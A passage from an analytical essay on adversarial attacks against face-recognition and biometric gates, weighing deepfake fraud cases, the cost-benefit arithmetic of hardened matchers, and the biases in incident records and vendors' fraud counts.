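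Part of the disagreement is over what "adversarial example" means. Gilmer and colleagues define it as any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. By that definition, the animated photographs in the tax case were adversarial examples, and real attackers have used them for years. The claim that attackers avoid adversarial examples is only plausible under the narrower definition common in research papers, where the term means a slightly altered version of an input that the model handled correctly.

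*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects network intrusions, repeats the point that nobody has concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such software. It adds that outsiders can't see a deployed model's gradients or easily query the model. But an attacker can optimise without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes to a file, keeps the one that helps most and repeats the process. Limits on attempts at a gate would hinder this method.

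The absence of optimised inputs from incident databases does not prove the sceptics right, because an attack that succeeded undetected would not be recorded. The same is true of any other undetected method, so this gives no reason to think that optimised inputs are common. Apruzzese and colleagues end their presentation by asking again whether real attackers compute gradients, and answer "We cannot prove it (yet)".

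A second reply is that attacks are getting cheaper. Reality Defender's employee needed only software that anyone can buy. But deepfakes have become cheaper too, and an attacker will compare the cost per success. Suppose, using invented figures, that a deepfake costs €50 per attempt and works 10% of the time, while an optimised pattern costs €2,000 and works 80% of the time. Each success then costs €500 with deepfakes and €2,500 with patterns, so a sensible attacker uses deepfakes. If a better liveness check cuts the deepfake's success rate to 1%, each success costs €5,000 and the pattern becomes the better choice. What fraudsters do today may therefore be a poor guide to what they will do once the simple methods stop working.

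### How rare an attack has to be before a defence is a waste

Gilmer and colleagues worry about defences that protect against small alterations but increase ordinary errors. An attacker can exploit those errors by presenting unaltered inputs until one works. At a gate, for example, a series of strangers could each try to enter until the classifier wrongly admits one.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, partly disagrees with his colleagues. He thinks the number of misclassified inputs matters less than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and use them against other models. He would weigh accuracy on ordinary inputs against accuracy under attack according to how often attackers are likely to appear. In an experiment the paper reproduces, one hardened image classifier was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

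The same calculation works for a gate if it includes the cost of each error. Suppose a hardened matcher refuses an additional share a of genuine users and stops an additional share b of attacks, and one false acceptance costs as much as K false rejections. If p is the share of attempts that are attacks of this kind, the hardened matcher is worthwhile when

p > a / (a + Kb).

With a = 1%, b = 50% and K = 1, attacks must make up about 2% of all attempts. If a false acceptance is 1,000 times as bad as a false rejection (K = 1,000), that share falls to one attempt in 50,000, or one attack every 25 days at the office gate with 2,000 decisions a day.

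Most offices probably face even fewer attacks than this from people with optimised patterns, which supports the sceptics. For a vault or a data centre, K may be far larger, and an attack every few years could justify the nuisance. Apruzzese and colleagues' advice to plan for the most likely threats is sound for an operator with a limited budget, as long as the operator considers the loss from each attack as well as its likelihood.

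### Why the cases give no success rate

None of these cases gives a success rate. Police in Murcia reported 38 attempts but not how many succeeded. In Nanjing, 23 attempts succeeded, but the total number of attempts is unknown. The man bought data on 1.95 million people but may have tried only a few dozen of them, so dividing 23 by 1.95 million would not give his success rate. The figures for Qingdao and Shanghai count videos and yuan, not attempts or successes.

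Even complete figures on known cases would give a misleading success rate, because whether a case becomes known depends partly on whether the attack succeeded. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts and 300 succeed, a true success rate of 30%. If operators notice 40% of the failures but only 2% of the successes, their records contain 280 failures and 6 successes, an apparent success rate of about 2%. Courts mostly see cases in which somebody lost money. If 20% of the successes and 1% of the failures reach court, court records contain 60 successes and 7 failures, an apparent success rate of about 90%.

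Incident databases also introduce errors. OECD's *AI Deepfake Used for Identity Fraud Uncovered After System Malfunction in Murcia* (2026) classifies the case as realised harm to individuals and institutions, although police have not said that any attempt succeeded. A count based on such entries would include Murcia as a successful attack.

An operator could measure false acceptances directly by picking admitted people at random and checking their identity in another way, such as with fingerprints. This takes many checks when intrusions are rare. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one entry in 50,000 is false takes about 150,000 checks that find no impostors. At 2,000 entries a day, the operator would have to check everybody for 75 days, and an intruder who heard about the checks would stay away until they ended.

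### Vendors' fraud counts

Companies that sell identity checks often publish the number of attacks they have blocked. Suppose a company examines 10 million selfies, 10,000 of which are attacks. Its software catches half of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine selfies, or about 100,000. If the company reports every flagged selfie as attempted fraud, it announces about 105,000 attempts, of which only 5,000 were real, and leaves out the 5,000 attacks it missed. If it then makes the software stricter and flags 2% of genuine selfies, the reported number nearly doubles even though fraud hasn't increased. A careful company would review flagged selfies before counting them, so readers need to know whether it did.

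According to an Interpol report cited in Biometric Update's article on the Murcia case, AI played a part in 55% of reported cybercrimes in Africa in 2025, but that figure includes crimes that have nothing to do with face recognition. The article also reports that deepfake incidents in Africa rose sevenfold between the second and fourth quarters of 2024. It gives no starting number, so the rise could have been from 10 to 70 or from 10,000 to 70,000.

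In a survey cited there by an executive at Feedzai, which sells fraud detection, 12% of US fraud victims in 2025 said they had noticed a deepfake or other use of AI. According to the survey, the true share may be higher. Victims are especially unlikely to notice attacks on face checks, because the fraudster shows the false face to the bank and the account holder never sees it. But some victims may blame AI for a fraud committed with a stolen password.

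Different companies' deepfake counts are hard to combine because one company may call any manipulated selfie a deepfake while another uses the word only for a swapped face. Singal (2026), in *Beyond ‘deepfake’*, reports that Persona, which sells identity checks, and researchers at the University at Buffalo have published a common vocabulary for selfie fraud. If companies adopt it, their counts will be easier to compare but will still include only detected fraud.
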